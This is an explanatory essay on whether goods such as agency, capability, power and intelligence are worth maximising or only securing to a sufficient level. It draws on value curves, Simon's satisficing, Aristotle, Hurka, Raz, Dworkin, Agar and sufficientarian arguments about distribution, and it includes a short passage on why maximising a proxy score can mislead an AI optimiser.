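# Whether valuable capacities such as agency should be maximised or only brought to a sufficient level

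## What it means to want as much as possible, or only enough

Most people value acting effectively, having real choices, being intelligent and holding some power over their circumstances. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how much of these goods is worth having. Some hold that more is always better. Others hold that a certain level is enough, and that going beyond it adds little, adds nothing or does harm. The disagreement matters for public policy because a government with limited money must decide whether to keep helping people who already do well. It also matters for the design of artificial intelligence because engineers often build AI systems to maximise a chosen quantity.

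### Agency, capability and power

Agency is a person's ability to set their own goals and act on them effectively. The economist Amartya Sen described an agent as someone who acts and brings about change, and whose success we can judge by that person's own values. Agency can therefore conflict with well-being. Someone who fasts for a cause exercises agency but may damage their health.

A capability is something a person is really able to do or be. *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) gives the examples of being well-nourished, getting married, being educated and travelling, and calls capabilities that a person has realised "functionings". A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one fasting could eat. Engineers also speak of an AI system's "capabilities", meaning the tasks it can do, but "ability" is the better word there because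 Sen's term concerns people's freedom.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including outcomes that other people oppose. Part of a person's power depends on their rank, so a country cannot give everyone more power over everyone else in the way that it can teach everyone to read.

People can value each of these goods for itself or for what it brings. Sen held that being able to choose is itself part of living well, so a person can lose something of value even when the options removed are ones they would not have taken. If freedom of choice mattered only as a means, a set of options would be worth exactly as much as the option a person takes from it. Much of the value of power and intelligence, however, lies in what they make possible later. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon suggested dividing the payoff of a choice into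 what the chooser consumes now and the "position" in which the choice leaves them for the future, with savings as an example. When a good is valuable only as a means, the end determines how much of it is worth having. Someone who needs money only for an operation has no use for more than the surgeon's fee, but someone with a life of open-ended projects may always have a use for more.

### Five value curves

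A value curve shows how valuable each amount of a good is. The table gives five shapes, each with a simple formula in which x is the amount.

| Value curve | Example | Does each further unit add less? | Is there a ceiling on value? | Is there a point where more adds nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | x | No | No | No |
| Flattens but never stops rising | log x | Yes | No | No |
| Rises towards a ceiling | x / (x + 10) | Yes | Yes, at 1 | No |
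| Step at a threshold | 0 below 10, then 1 | No, one unit makes all the difference | Yes, at 1 | Yes, at 10 |
| Peaks and falls | 20x − x² | Yes | Yes, at 100 | Yes, at 10, and more then does harm |

If value rises in a straight line, the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, as when a charity counts every life saved equally. Income is the usual example of a flattening curve, since an extra hundred dollars is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, but still worth something. A curve with a ceiling also flattens, but its total value can't exceed a fixed limit, however much of the good there is. For a candidate who wants only the certificate, the value of an exam score is a step at the pass mark. The value of a medicine peaks at a certain dose, because too much of it is poisonous.

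People often conflate the terms "diminishing", "bounded", "satiable" and "threshold" when arguing about value. A good has diminishing marginal value if each further unit adds less than the one before. Its value is bounded if there is a ceiling on the total. It is satiable if, at some point, a further unit adds no value. A threshold is a level that counts as enough for a stated purpose.

An old gambling puzzle shows the difference between "diminishing" and "bounded". In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the average winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and the series never ends, so the average is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli responded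 by proposing that the value, or utility, of money follows a logarithmic curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that every doubling on this curve adds the same utility, so going from $2 to $4 is as good as going from $512 to $1,024. A player with no other money should then value the game at just $4.

Bernoulli's answer works only for those particular prizes. The economist Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that a casino can always raise them, and the HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox* shows how, by doubling the utility of the prize with each toss instead of the prize itself. If utility is the logarithm of money to base 2, prizes of $4, $16, $256 and $65,536 have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the average utility is again infinite. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit. The same reasoning applies to any good.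 Someone for whom power has diminishing but unbounded value may still accept a nearly certain loss for a tiny chance of a large enough gain.

A ceiling on value does not imply satiation. If x units are worth x / (x + 10), then 990 units are worth 0.99 and 1,990 units are worth 0.995. The extra thousand units add only 0.005, but a person who cares about nothing else still has a reason to want them. A ceiling also does not have to be low. The essay *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a moral view unbounded if it sets no limit in principle on attainable value. One example is the kind of utilitarianism on which enough happy people can add up to any total. The essay also contrasts "easygoing" views, on which many possible futures come close to the best one, with "fussy" views, on which few do. A bounded view is not necessarily easygoing. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examined both bounded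 and unbounded views in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) and judged most of the plausible ones fussy.

The philosopher Joseph Raz claimed that the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are all "diminishing and satiable", two distinct properties. In *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, Edward (2022) explains that people can completely meet a satiable principle, whereas they can always satisfy an insatiable one to a higher degree. Raz counted "make people happy" as satiable and "maximise pleasure" as insatiable. Edward objects using a case Raz himself discussed, in which a lifeguard can save either three drowning people or two others, but not all five. Raz held that there is reason to save all five, and that the lifeguard should save the three because this comes closer to full compliance. Edward replies that Raz has accepted a demand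 nobody can meet, and so can no longer rule out insatiable demands.

The objection is weaker than it looks. The demand to save all five is fully met once all five are safe, and the distance between the swimmers prevents the lifeguard from getting there. Edward's case does remove one possible reason for believing in satiable principles, the thought that morality never requires the impossible. It also shows that, short of the satiation point, a person who wants enough and a person who wants as much as possible will often do the same thing.

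A threshold need not mark satiation either. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and political participation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she holds that constitutions should guarantee these to everyone up to a certain threshold. One can accept that guarantee and still believe that education beyond the threshold makes a life better. Satiation can also occur gradually, without a threshold. A hungry person enjoys each slice of bread a little less than the last until they want no more.

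### The value of a good and the objective of an optimiser

Three questions need separate answers: how valuable a good is, what a person or government should aim at, and what score engineers should give an AI system to optimise.

The claim that something should be maximised goes beyond the claim that it is valuable, though the difference is easy to miss. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critical review of a book by MacAskill, identifies the further claim as the utilitarian idea that "the appropriate response to value is to maximize it". The reviewers think this idea leads to deeply problematic conclusions. A person may believe that the value of friendship has no upper limit and still respond to it by being loyal to the friends they have, rather than by trying to make as many friends as possible.

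Governments face a further choice, because they must divide a good among many people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a capability theory of justice needs both a "metric", which specifies the capabilities that count, and a "rule" for distributing them. Theorists who share the metric disagree about the rule. According to the philosopher Jens Peter Brune, Elizabeth Anderson and Nussbaum favour, to varying degrees, a sufficiency view, on which what matters is that everyone has enough. Richard Arneson leans towards equality. Ingrid Robeyns leaves room for a priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. None of these rules follows from the shape of a value curve alone, and the choice is harder because some people cost more to help than others.

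The gap between value and instruction is wider still with an AI system. A maximiser is an agent that picks whichever option scores highest on its objective. Its designers can seldom write down the good they care about, so they choose a measurable proxy. Suppose that human agency is valuable without limit, and that engineers score a system by the number of options open to each person. Adding a thousand brands of toothpaste would raise the score, while a marriage or a long lease would lower it because commitments close off options, even though making commitments is one of the main things people use their agency for. The system would also ignore anything the score leaves out, so it would prefer a plan that gave everyone one more option and destroyed their privacy to a plan that left both alone.

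A good may therefore be valuable without limit and still be a bad thing to tell an optimiser to maximise. The score can differ from what people value, and the problem gets worse as the optimiser gets better at finding options where they differ. This objection would not apply if the score captured everything of value with the right weights. So an engineer who thinks the value of agency has no limit may still cap the score as a precaution. Whether the cap makes a powerful system safe depends on how the system chooses among the options that reach it.

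### Satisficing as a way to save effort and as a moral claim

"Satisficing" is the usual name for settling on what is good enough, and it covers two quite different ideas. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, traces the notion to Simon's 1955 article and defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an "aspiration level", without optimising. Simon used the word a year later, writing that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general "optimize".

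Simon was concerned with the limited computing power of real choosers. Economists of his day assumed that a rational person could put a value on every possible outcome of every action, and often a probability too. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in complex situations. He proposed that people instead sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. He used chess to show how much work this saves. By his rough estimate, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly winning position, not necessarily the best move, he had to examine fewer than a hundred variations in each of two test positions.

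Simon's other example is a house sale in which the owner regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon did not deny the obvious objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000. One of his replies was that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another was that a two-valued scale, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, may approximate a curve on which value rises ever more slowly with price. A person who speaks of "good enough" may thus believe in such a curve and use the two-valued scale as shorthand.

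In an appendix, Simon worked out the best possible acceptance price. It equals the average price the owner can expect if the house stays unsold that day and the owner sets later acceptance prices optimally. To calculate it, the owner would need to know how likely every possible future offer is. An owner without that knowledge starts high, watches the offers and adjusts. What counts as enough for Simon therefore changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. A moral threshold cannot change in this way. If human dignity requires a certain level of nourishment, it still requires that level when food is scarce.

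Satisficing in Simon's sense need not be cautious or modest. Michael Byron, in his *Introduction* to the 2004 collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, imagines a man at a racetrack with $10 to bet. The man would be satisfied to win more than $100, or to lose his stake after having had a chance at a big win, but not to go home with the money he came with. Under Simon's rule, he should bet on the 24-to-1 outsider, the only choice whose possible outcomes would all satisfy him. Byron also reports the philosopher David Schmidtz's remark that the opposite of moderation is immoderation, not maximising. A satisficer can therefore be immoderate, for example by finding three dozen cookies a satisfactory serving.

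The moral idea of settling for enough concerns cases where there is no need to save effort. In *Two Views of Satisficing*, Michael Slote (2004) distinguishes two conceptions of taking less than the best. On the instrumental conception, it makes sense only when maximising is impossible or when settling now serves the best result overall. The minority opinion, which Slote has defended, is that it can be rational in itself. In Byron's illustration, a man has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz, prefers the Zinfandel, and would find either satisfactory. Slote would allow him to open the Shiraz. Simon's house-seller, by contrast, takes the highest offer if several acceptable ones come in on the same day, since search costs are then no longer a factor.

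Slote's position also differs from a belief in satiation. Once a person is satiated, the better bottle is no longer better for them, whereas Slote's drinker agrees that it is better and still leaves it in the rack. Many philosophers find this puzzling, Byron explains, because if a preference already sums up all of a person's reasons, nothing remains to count in favour of the lesser bottle, the Shiraz. Slote's defenders can answer that rationality, like duty, sets a minimum that people may exceed but need not. They must then give up the assumption that the balance of reasons always settles what a rational person must do.

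In ethics, the same structure is a reply to the objection that utilitarianism asks too much of people. The moral satisficer permits an act that does enough good, even where another would do more. Proposals differ on how to measure "enough". According to *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Slote sets a threshold of utility and Richard Chappell a threshold of burdensomeness, while the article itself proposes a sufficiently high ratio between the two. On all three proposals, a better outcome is still better, but people are not always required to bring about the best one. Critics reply that any version lenient enough to lighten the burden will also permit plainly unacceptable acts. For example, it would let someone pass by a stranger they could rescue without any sacrifice, on the ground that things are already going well enough.

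## Philosophical arguments on whether more of a good capacity is always better for a person

A pianist may stop practising because better technique would add nothing to her playing, or because practice takes time away from her children. Only the first reason concerns the value of technique, since in the second case better technique would still be worth having. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether she would be better off with more technique if gaining it took no time, money or attention. If she would, she stopped because of what practice took from the rest of her life. A quicker way of learning would then give her a reason to start again, which it would not do if her technique were already as good as her music could use.

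### Aristotle on tools and goods of the soul

Aristotle thought that some goods have a natural limit and others have none. In Book VII of the *Politics* (in *The Complete Aristotle*), he argues that external goods such as property are instruments, and that the task an instrument serves limits how much of it a person can use. Any more must do harm, or at best no good. Goods of the soul, meaning virtues such as courage and practical wisdom, become more useful the greater they are. He adds that people choose property and bodily goods for the sake of the soul, not the reverse.

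Aristotle argues further in Book I that no craft needs tools of unlimited size or number, and that wealth is a stock of tools for running a household or a city. But a craft pursues its end without limit. A doctor, for example, wants patients to be as healthy as possible but can use only so much medicine. Aristotle thought that people who accumulate money endlessly have mistaken a tool for an end, often because their desires are unlimited and they want unlimited means to satisfy them.

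When a tool serves a limited end, having more of it eventually stops helping. A household with all the oil it can burn, store or trade gains nothing from a free barrel. But Aristotle assumed that a good life needs only a moderate amount of property, and an open-ended project such as ridding the world of malaria sets no such limit.

Agency and intelligence do not fit neatly on either side of Aristotle's division, because they belong to the mind but can serve bad ends as well as good ones. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes cleverness as the power to hit whatever target a person has set, which is admirable if the target is noble and mere villainy if it is not. Practical wisdom also includes having the right target. Agency is closer to cleverness, so his claim that virtue has no limit does not apply to it.

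That claim is also partly true by definition. Aristotle counts too much boldness as rashness, not courage, so nobody can have too much courage. If one defined intelligence in the same way, as reasoning ability put to good use, then more of it would always be better, but the definition would not help anyone decide how much reasoning ability to want.

### Hurka on developing human nature

The philosopher Thomas Hurka set aside the contrast between tools and virtues and based a moral theory on the development of human capacities. According to Haji (2010), in *Consequentialist Perfectionism*, the theory holds first that developing the properties that make up human nature is good in itself, and second that we morally ought to promote the greatest development of everyone's nature. For Hurka, these properties include our physical nature and our ability to reason about what to believe and what to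 do. On this view, a person who understands more, or carries out more far-reaching plans, has a better life in that respect even without enjoying it more.

Hurka argued in 1987 that options contribute to agency. Suppose one person takes the only job available and another chooses the same job over nine others. The second person has also turned down nine jobs, so more of what happens in their life is their own doing. On this reasoning, every further option adds to agency, though it may add little if, for example, the tenth job is almost identical to the ninth.

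Critics have concentrated on the appeal to human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of this appeal have to say which properties are central to human nature and explain why developing them is good for people. Other perfectionists avoid this difficulty by listing objective goods, such as knowledge and achievement. They need a separate argument that more of each good is always better, because listing a good does not establish how its value changes with the amount.

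Hurka's principle implies that greater development is always an improvement, so it rules out a point beyond which further development adds no value. It still allows each gain to add less value than the last, even if the total approaches a limit it never reaches. It is unclear how the principle applies to abilities that no human being has had. For example, a memory that stored every conversation word for word might count as developing human nature or as replacing it.

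In practice, even a follower of Hurka will often stop developing a capacity early. People have limited time for the body, understanding and practical projects, and Hurka considers whether a specialised life is better than a well-rounded one. A talented mathematician may stop at a modest level because climbing mountains crowds out further mathematics. If roundedness has value of its own, more mathematics would also add less to a lopsided life than to a balanced one, even if it took nothing away from other pursuits.

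### Intelligence and liberty as means to any end

A different argument for wanting more makes no claim about human nature. John Rawls, in his theory of justice, described "primary goods" as things that rational people want whatever else they want, and of which they prefer more to less. Liberties, opportunities and wealth are among them, and he counted intelligence and imagination as natural ones. The reasoning has three premises:

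1. Better general means raise a person's chance of success at almost any goal.
2. People do not know exactly which goals they will have in future.
3. Nobody is forced to use a means that they have.

A general means is useful for many different ends, so it seems that having more of it may help and cannot hurt. We want money, for example, partly to buy particular things, but also to satisfy desires we cannot yet predict. The philosopher Ian Carter calls this second kind of value "non-specific".

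The second premise is the most persuasive, because people's tastes and commitments change, and it helps to explore options before settling. But it better supports the view that each addition is worth less than the last than the view that every addition is worth the same. For example, a person's first savings cover rent and illness, while later savings cover emergencies that are less likely or matter less. Few people have no unfinished goals and no chance of acquiring any, and only for them would further savings have no value.

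The third premise is the weak one. In *Dworkin on choice*, notes for a university course, Green (2012) explains how the philosopher Gerald Dworkin used this weakness against Rawls. Rawls wanted everyone to have the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, and thought that a person who did not want so much could leave it unused. But everyone else gets the same liberty, so someone who never pollutes a river still has to live downstream of those who do. The reply that a person need not use the extra liberty works only when one person gets it and nobody else reacts to it.

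### Raz on an adequate range of options

Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, not necessarily the largest possible one. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. The man can choose little beyond when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. Raz also imagined a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her. All her choices are momentous because a mistake would kill her. Neither leads an autonomous life. A hundred more trivial choices would not help the man in the pit, so the variety of options must matter as well as their number.

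In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall quotes Raz's test. People must have options that let them exercise, over a lifetime, all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to exercise, and they must be free to leave any of these capacities undeveloped. The drives include those to move about, use the senses, and engage the imagination and affections. Raz thought that once people have such options, adding more does little for their autonomy.

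Wall agrees that "more is better" is the wrong rule, for two reasons. First, commitments close off options, so a rule of always seeking the widest possible range would count against marrying. Second, some options entice people away from their own plans, as the sirens' song would have done to Ulysses. Such an option can leave a person less able to live as they intended, even if it takes nothing else away from them.

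In Wall's cases, the value of a person's options does fall as their number grows, for reasons unrelated to a lack of time or money. But the enticed person loses control over their own life, which is part of agency. The cases therefore show that the number of options is a poor measure of agency, not that anyone has too much of it.

Wall disagrees with Raz about stopping at an "adequate" range of options. He imagines a man called Henry, who already has an adequate range, and supposes that others could offer him one more option that would interest him. Anyone who cares about Henry's autonomy has a reason to offer it, though the burden on other people may outweigh that reason. Raz's test thus marks a threshold at which a life counts as autonomous, and more options may still be better above it. Wall also doubts that the threshold is in the right place. An Old Order Amish community seems to pass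 the test, although he thinks it does not support autonomy, while a man who has built his life around a family farm may lose his autonomy when the farm fails, even if a hundred other jobs are open to him.

Raz's more general claim, that the ideals at the foundation of morality are all satiable, would directly imply that autonomy has an upper limit. He gave little evidence for this claim. In a passage that Edward quotes, Raz says that all he can do to support "this sweeping conclusion" is to examine "one popular candidate" for a fundamental principle, which was happiness. It makes sense to say that a person is completely happy, with nothing important missing, but complete autonomy is harder to picture, because unchosen circumstances shape every life. Raz treated autonomy as a matter of degree and called the autonomous person only part author of their life.

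### Dworkin on options that harm the person who has them

In *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), Dworkin argued that extra options can make a person worse off, because having an option changes a person's situation even if they do not want it. This challenges the common assumption among economists that people can ignore options they do not want. Deciding takes time, effort and information. If people could have chosen otherwise, others can hold them responsible for the result. When everyone knows that a person has an option, that person can also face pressure to use it or to conform to what others do with theirs.

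In *Dworkin on Choice*, Green discusses an example in which prenatal tests and legal abortion give parents a choice about having a child with Down's syndrome. Parents now face a decision that earlier parents did not. They have to weigh the child's prospects, their own lives and the kind of people they want to be, and many find this terrifying. Green adds that other people will pressure them in both directions, and that a society may feel less obliged to help if it sees having the child as the parents' own choice.

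The blog post *Harmful Options* attributes part of the problem with extra options to limited minds. An idealised reasoner loses nothing by considering one more option, but a real one spends effort on it. For example, a chess program could be invincible with a single line of code if the only legal move were always the winning one. Effort spent on extra options crowds out other uses of that effort, and a trusted adviser who sorted the options for free would remove this problem. How often having many options burdens people in practice is an empirical question.

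Better reasoning would not remove all the harms of having more options, however. In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman argues that some options harm people even if they never choose wrongly. One example, from Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining, is a union leader whose members refuse any pay cut. He is in a stronger position than a leader who is free to offer one, because management knows that pressing him is useless. Another example, from Dworkin, is a night cashier who is worth robbing because he can open the safe. If a robber holds a gun to his head, he does best to open it, but he can consistently wish that he had never had the combination.

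Velleman adds the example of a dinner invitation. Someone who hasn't been invited is absent by default. Once invited, they can accept or refuse, but can no longer stay away without refusing, and both options may be worse than never having been asked. Velleman thinks a recognised right to assisted death could harm some patients in this way, because they could no longer go on living without seeming to owe other people a justification. He accepts that helping someone to die is sometimes right, but objects to making it a standing option for patients.

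These harms pass the test from the pianist example, because knowing the safe's combination makes the cashier worse off even though he gives up nothing to know it. But they depend on what other people do when they know about the option. Some of them also result from lacking a further power. A cashier who could set a time lock would be able to open the safe in the morning but not for robbers at night. Velleman points out that such an extra power does not always help, since asking people whether they would like an invitation can be as awkward as inviting them.

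Such cases do not establish a general level of "enough", and Dworkin set out only to show that more choice is sometimes worse. His doubt that having choices is valuable for its own sake comes closer to setting a ceiling. He thought that being recognised as someone capable of choosing has that kind of value. A fiftieth brand of bottled water adds nothing to that recognition, whereas removing a person's vote takes some away. If Dworkin is right, more choice eventually stops adding intrinsic value, and the rest of its value depends on what the options are good for.

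Optimists about choice reply that a prosperous farmer in 1800 might have thought his range of occupations, journeys and books was ample, yet hardly anyone today would accept it. People are poor judges of which future options they would come to value. This is a good reason to distrust a limit that happens to match what well-off people already have, but it cannot show that no limit exists.

### Agar on abilities far beyond the human range

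In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Nicholas Agar defends moderate enhancement of human beings and opposes radical enhancement. His argument concerns abilities themselves, so it does not depend on how other people react or on how hard it is to choose. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines moderate enhancement as improving an ability to a level within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and radical enhancement as improving it to a level that greatly exceeds what is currently possible. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) places him between "bioconservatives", who oppose enhancement as such, and transhumanists, who welcome all forms of it.

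Agar describes an objective ideal, on which the value of an enhancement grows with its size. He favours an anthropocentric ideal, on which human standards help determine that value and a larger enhancement can be worth less than a smaller one. To support this, he distinguishes the instrumental value of an ability, which comes from its results, from its intrinsic value, which comes from exercising it. A motorcycle covers the marathon course faster than any runner and is more useful for delivering a parcel, but few people would turn out to admire its performance. People care about running partly because they can imagine what the effort feels like. If a runner's body worked more like an engine, running might no longer be worth doing for its own sake.

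If this is right, the intrinsic value of an ability peaks at some level. Making enhancement free would not prevent the loss beyond that level, because the enhancement itself causes it. But total value, which includes instrumental value, may have no maximum. Suppose that x units of an ability have an intrinsic value of 20x − x², which peaks at 10 units, and that this value falls to zero at 20 units and stays there. Suppose each unit also adds 4 points of instrumental value. The total then rises to 144 at 12 units and falls to 80 at 20 units. Beyond that, instrumental value keeps growing, and the total passes 144 again at 36 units. So Agar's argument favours moderate enhancement overall only if the instrumental benefits also level off, or if people can get them in another way. They often can. For example, a telescope lets an astronomer see distant galaxies without new eyes.

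Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 that anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise an ability should also ask whether it would be good to lower it. If both changes seem bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one, because people tend to favour whatever they are used to. Agar has an explanation, which many critics of enhancement lack. He argues that the present level is best because human abilities set the standards by which human beings value what they do.

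The same answer leaves Agar open to another objection. If standards follow abilities, a radically enhanced person would acquire new standards and might find today's marathons as dull as adults find peekaboo. Agar can say that people now have no reason to welcome a life they would not recognise as theirs. That gives someone a reason to avoid the change, but it does not show that the changed life would be worse for the person living it. Agar's boundary also moves, because each moderate improvement raises what is "currently possible". A long series of them could therefore reach a level that he would reject if it were reached in a single step.

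### Deliberately choosing less

Slote's defence of settling for less than the best also covers moderation. In one of his examples, a man who has had a good lunch and is not hungry turns down a snack within easy reach. He would enjoy it but feels no need of it. Slote thinks this is perfectly rational, even though the man is not watching his weight or avoiding effort. The snack is also free, so he would not have to give up anything else to have it.

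Many readers will suspect that the man is still maximising, because declining the snack may serve something else he values, such as not being someone who grabs every pleasure. Slote denies that moderation needs any such benefit. The disagreement is hard to settle with examples, because a critic can always add another benefit to the description of the case.

The idea faces a clearer difficulty in moral theory. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of the view that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, and argued that every version permits people to bring about a less than best outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose that an outcome worth 100 is good enough, and that an outcome worth 150 will come about if a woman sits still. She can reduce it to 100 by pressing a button. Under this view she may press it, although nobody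 gains and 50 units of good are lost. Even if the outcome had to be worth at least 80 per cent of the best available, she could still destroy 30 units.

One possible repair is to permit less than the best only when the best would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argued that such repairs fail too. One could fail if the best act would take the woman a day's work, because she would then be free to choose any act that is good enough, which might still include pressing the button.

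*Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, by Slater, describes a more careful reply from Richard Yetter Chappell. On this view, there is a limit to how much willpower a situation can demand of a person, and people must do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are making. The woman is not allowed to press the button, because sitting still takes no more effort and does more good. She may still keep some of her income if giving it all away would take more willpower than the limit.

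The reply deals with the button case, but the ceiling on required willpower seems to permit a furious man to kill someone if he would need more willpower than that to stop himself. Chappell can set the ceiling higher when the stakes are higher, but the more closely he adjusts it to our judgements about particular acts, the less it explains those judgements.

Chappell's version also gives little support to Slote's view. It excuses people from the best act only when that act is too hard for them. Turning down the free snack saves hardly any effort, so under a similar principle about a person's own good, it would be a small mistake.

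Bradley's button can be adapted to personal abilities by imagining a woman whose memory is better than she needs for any of her purposes, and a painless drug that would reduce it to a sufficient level. If memory above that level is worth nothing, she loses nothing of value by taking the drug. Most people would think her foolish to take it, if only because she might need the memory one day. They could also see nothing wrong with her refusing a second drug that would improve her memory further. Anyone who makes both judgments believes that memory above the sufficient level is worth something, but that she does not have to pursue it.

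## How diminishing value and unequal costs decide where to stop

A person pursuing a good does best to stop when the next unit would cost more than it is worth. The stopping point therefore depends on both the cost and the value of each additional unit. When several people need the good and some cost more to help than others, whoever pays must also decide whose gains come first.

### One person's stopping point

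Suppose a woman is learning a language and that x units of fluency are worth 100 ln x to her, where ln is the natural logarithm. At x units, one more is worth about 100/x. If each unit requires her to give up 2 units of value elsewhere in her life, she gains by continuing until 100/x falls to 2, at x = 50. If better teaching cuts what she gives up per unit to 0.02, she gains by continuing to x = 5,000. She gives up 100 in total either way, so better teaching leaves her with no more value from the rest of her life.

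Suppose instead that her curve is 100(1 − e^(−x/10)), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. One more unit is then worth about 10e^(−x/10). She stops at about 16 units if each unit costs 2, and at about 62 if each costs 0.02. The cheaper lessons raise the value of her fluency from 80 to 99.8, while her total spending falls from 32 to just over 1. If she only wants to pass an exam that requires 20 units, and passing is worth 100, she stops at 20 in both cases.

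| Value curve | Stop if a unit costs 2 | Costs 0.02 | Costs 0.0002 | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 1 per unit | Does not start | Never | Never | Never |
| 100 ln x | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 | Never |
| 100(1 − e^(−x/10)) | About 16 | About 62 | About 108 | Never |
| Step worth 100 at x = 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Diminishing value alone does little to restrain an agent whose costs are very low. A ceiling on value restrains it more, because each hundredfold fall in cost then moves the stopping point by only about 46 units. But when more is free, only satiation removes the reason to continue. People seldom notice this in their own lives because even a free lesson takes up an evening of their limited time.

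### Two people who cost different amounts to help

Sen preferred to judge people's situations by capability rather than income, partly because people need different amounts of money to be able to do the same things. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need ramps and an adapted car to get around a city as freely as a neighbour. Suppose A and B both score 4 for mobility, and 6 is enough to get around independently. Each further point costs 1 unit of money for A and 4 for B, and a council has 12 units to spend.

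If the council maximises the sum of the two scores, it spends everything on A, who reaches 16 while B stays at 4. Maximising the sum of logarithms gives the same result, even though that rule gives more weight to a point for whoever has less. At a score of 4, a point for B is worth 1/4, or 1/16 per unit of money. A unit spent on A is worth more than that until A reaches 16, when the budget runs out, so B would get help only if the budget were more than 12 units.

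Minimising the sum of 1/x favours low scores more strongly. The value of an extra point is then inversely proportional to the square of the score, and the best plan puts A at twice B's level, at about 10.7 and 5.3. B is still short of 6, although the council could spend 10 to bring both people to 6 and have 2 left over. For B to reach 6 under the best plan, the value of an extra point has to fall much faster as the score rises. Minimising the sum of 1/x⁴, for example, gives about 7.9 and 6.0.

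These curves can represent the idea that each extra point of mobility improves a person's life less than the last. They can also represent the priority view, which holds that the same improvement matters more when it goes to someone whose life is worse. Someone can accept both ideas, which makes the combined curve steeper than either alone.

With a budget of 6, the council can bring A to the threshold for 2, but it can no longer bring B there, because that would cost 8. If it aims to have as many people as possible at 6 or above, it has no use for the remaining 4, which would only raise B from 4 to 5. If it aimed to minimise the total shortfall below 6, it would spend the 4 on B.

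| Rule | Scores of A and B with a budget of 12 | With a budget of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 16 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Largest sum of logarithms | 16 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Smallest sum of 1/x | 10.7 and 5.3 | 8.7 and 4.3 |
| Equal scores | 6.4 and 6.4 | 5.2 and 5.2 |
| Most people at 6 or above | 6 and 6, with 2 left over | 6 and 4, with 4 left over |
| Smallest total shortfall below 6 | 6 and 6, with 2 left over | 6 and 5 |

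Sometimes the right rule is to maximise the number of people who have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units are available. If they share equally, each gets four units and all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. Mobility is different because falling short of 5 doesn't make the first four units useless, and a person at 5 can simply do more than a person at 4.

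Supporters of a threshold therefore have to say what it means to give priority to people below it. In *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Timmer (2021) distinguishes two kinds of priority, one for any benefit to people below the threshold and one for benefits that lift people over it. He thinks a sufficiency view needs both and must specify which comes first when they conflict. With a budget of 6, the two need not conflict, because the council can lift A over the threshold and still help B. If it had only 2 to spend, lifting A over the threshold would leave nothing for B.

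### Frankfurt and Crisp on why enough is enough

Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters about money is that everyone has enough, and that once they do, it makes no moral difference whether some have more. He held that people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than they do. They may still welcome more, as a teacher who is content with her salary may be glad of a rise.

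The philosopher Paula Casal later divided this position into two claims. In the summary given in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007), the positive thesis is that living above a certain threshold is important, and the negative thesis is that certain additional distributive requirements are irrelevant. Hardly anyone objects to the positive thesis, so the dispute is about the negative one, which would make the council indifferent to how it distributes anything beyond 6.

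Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) gives the most detailed argument for a cut-off. Crisp first objects to valuing equality for its own sake. If half of a population lives at a welfare level of 99 and the other half at 100, reducing everyone to 9 would make them equal. Anyone who values equality in this way must regard the change as an improvement in one respect, although it benefits nobody. The priority view avoids this result because it gives weight to how badly off people are, whether or not others are better off.

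Crisp then argues that the priority view fails too. He gives the step from level 1 to level 2 a weight of 100, the next step 99, and so on down to 1. Ten people in pain are at level 1, and treatment would raise each of them to 51. The treatment is worth 3,775 for each person and 37,750 in total. The alternative is to give 15,000 people at level 98 a very good chocolate that raises each of them to 99. That step has a weight of 3, so the chocolates are worth 45,000 and outweigh the treatment. With these weights, 12,584 chocolates would be enough. Steeper weights raise the number required, but enough chocolates will still outweigh the treatment as long as the weight at the top stays above zero.

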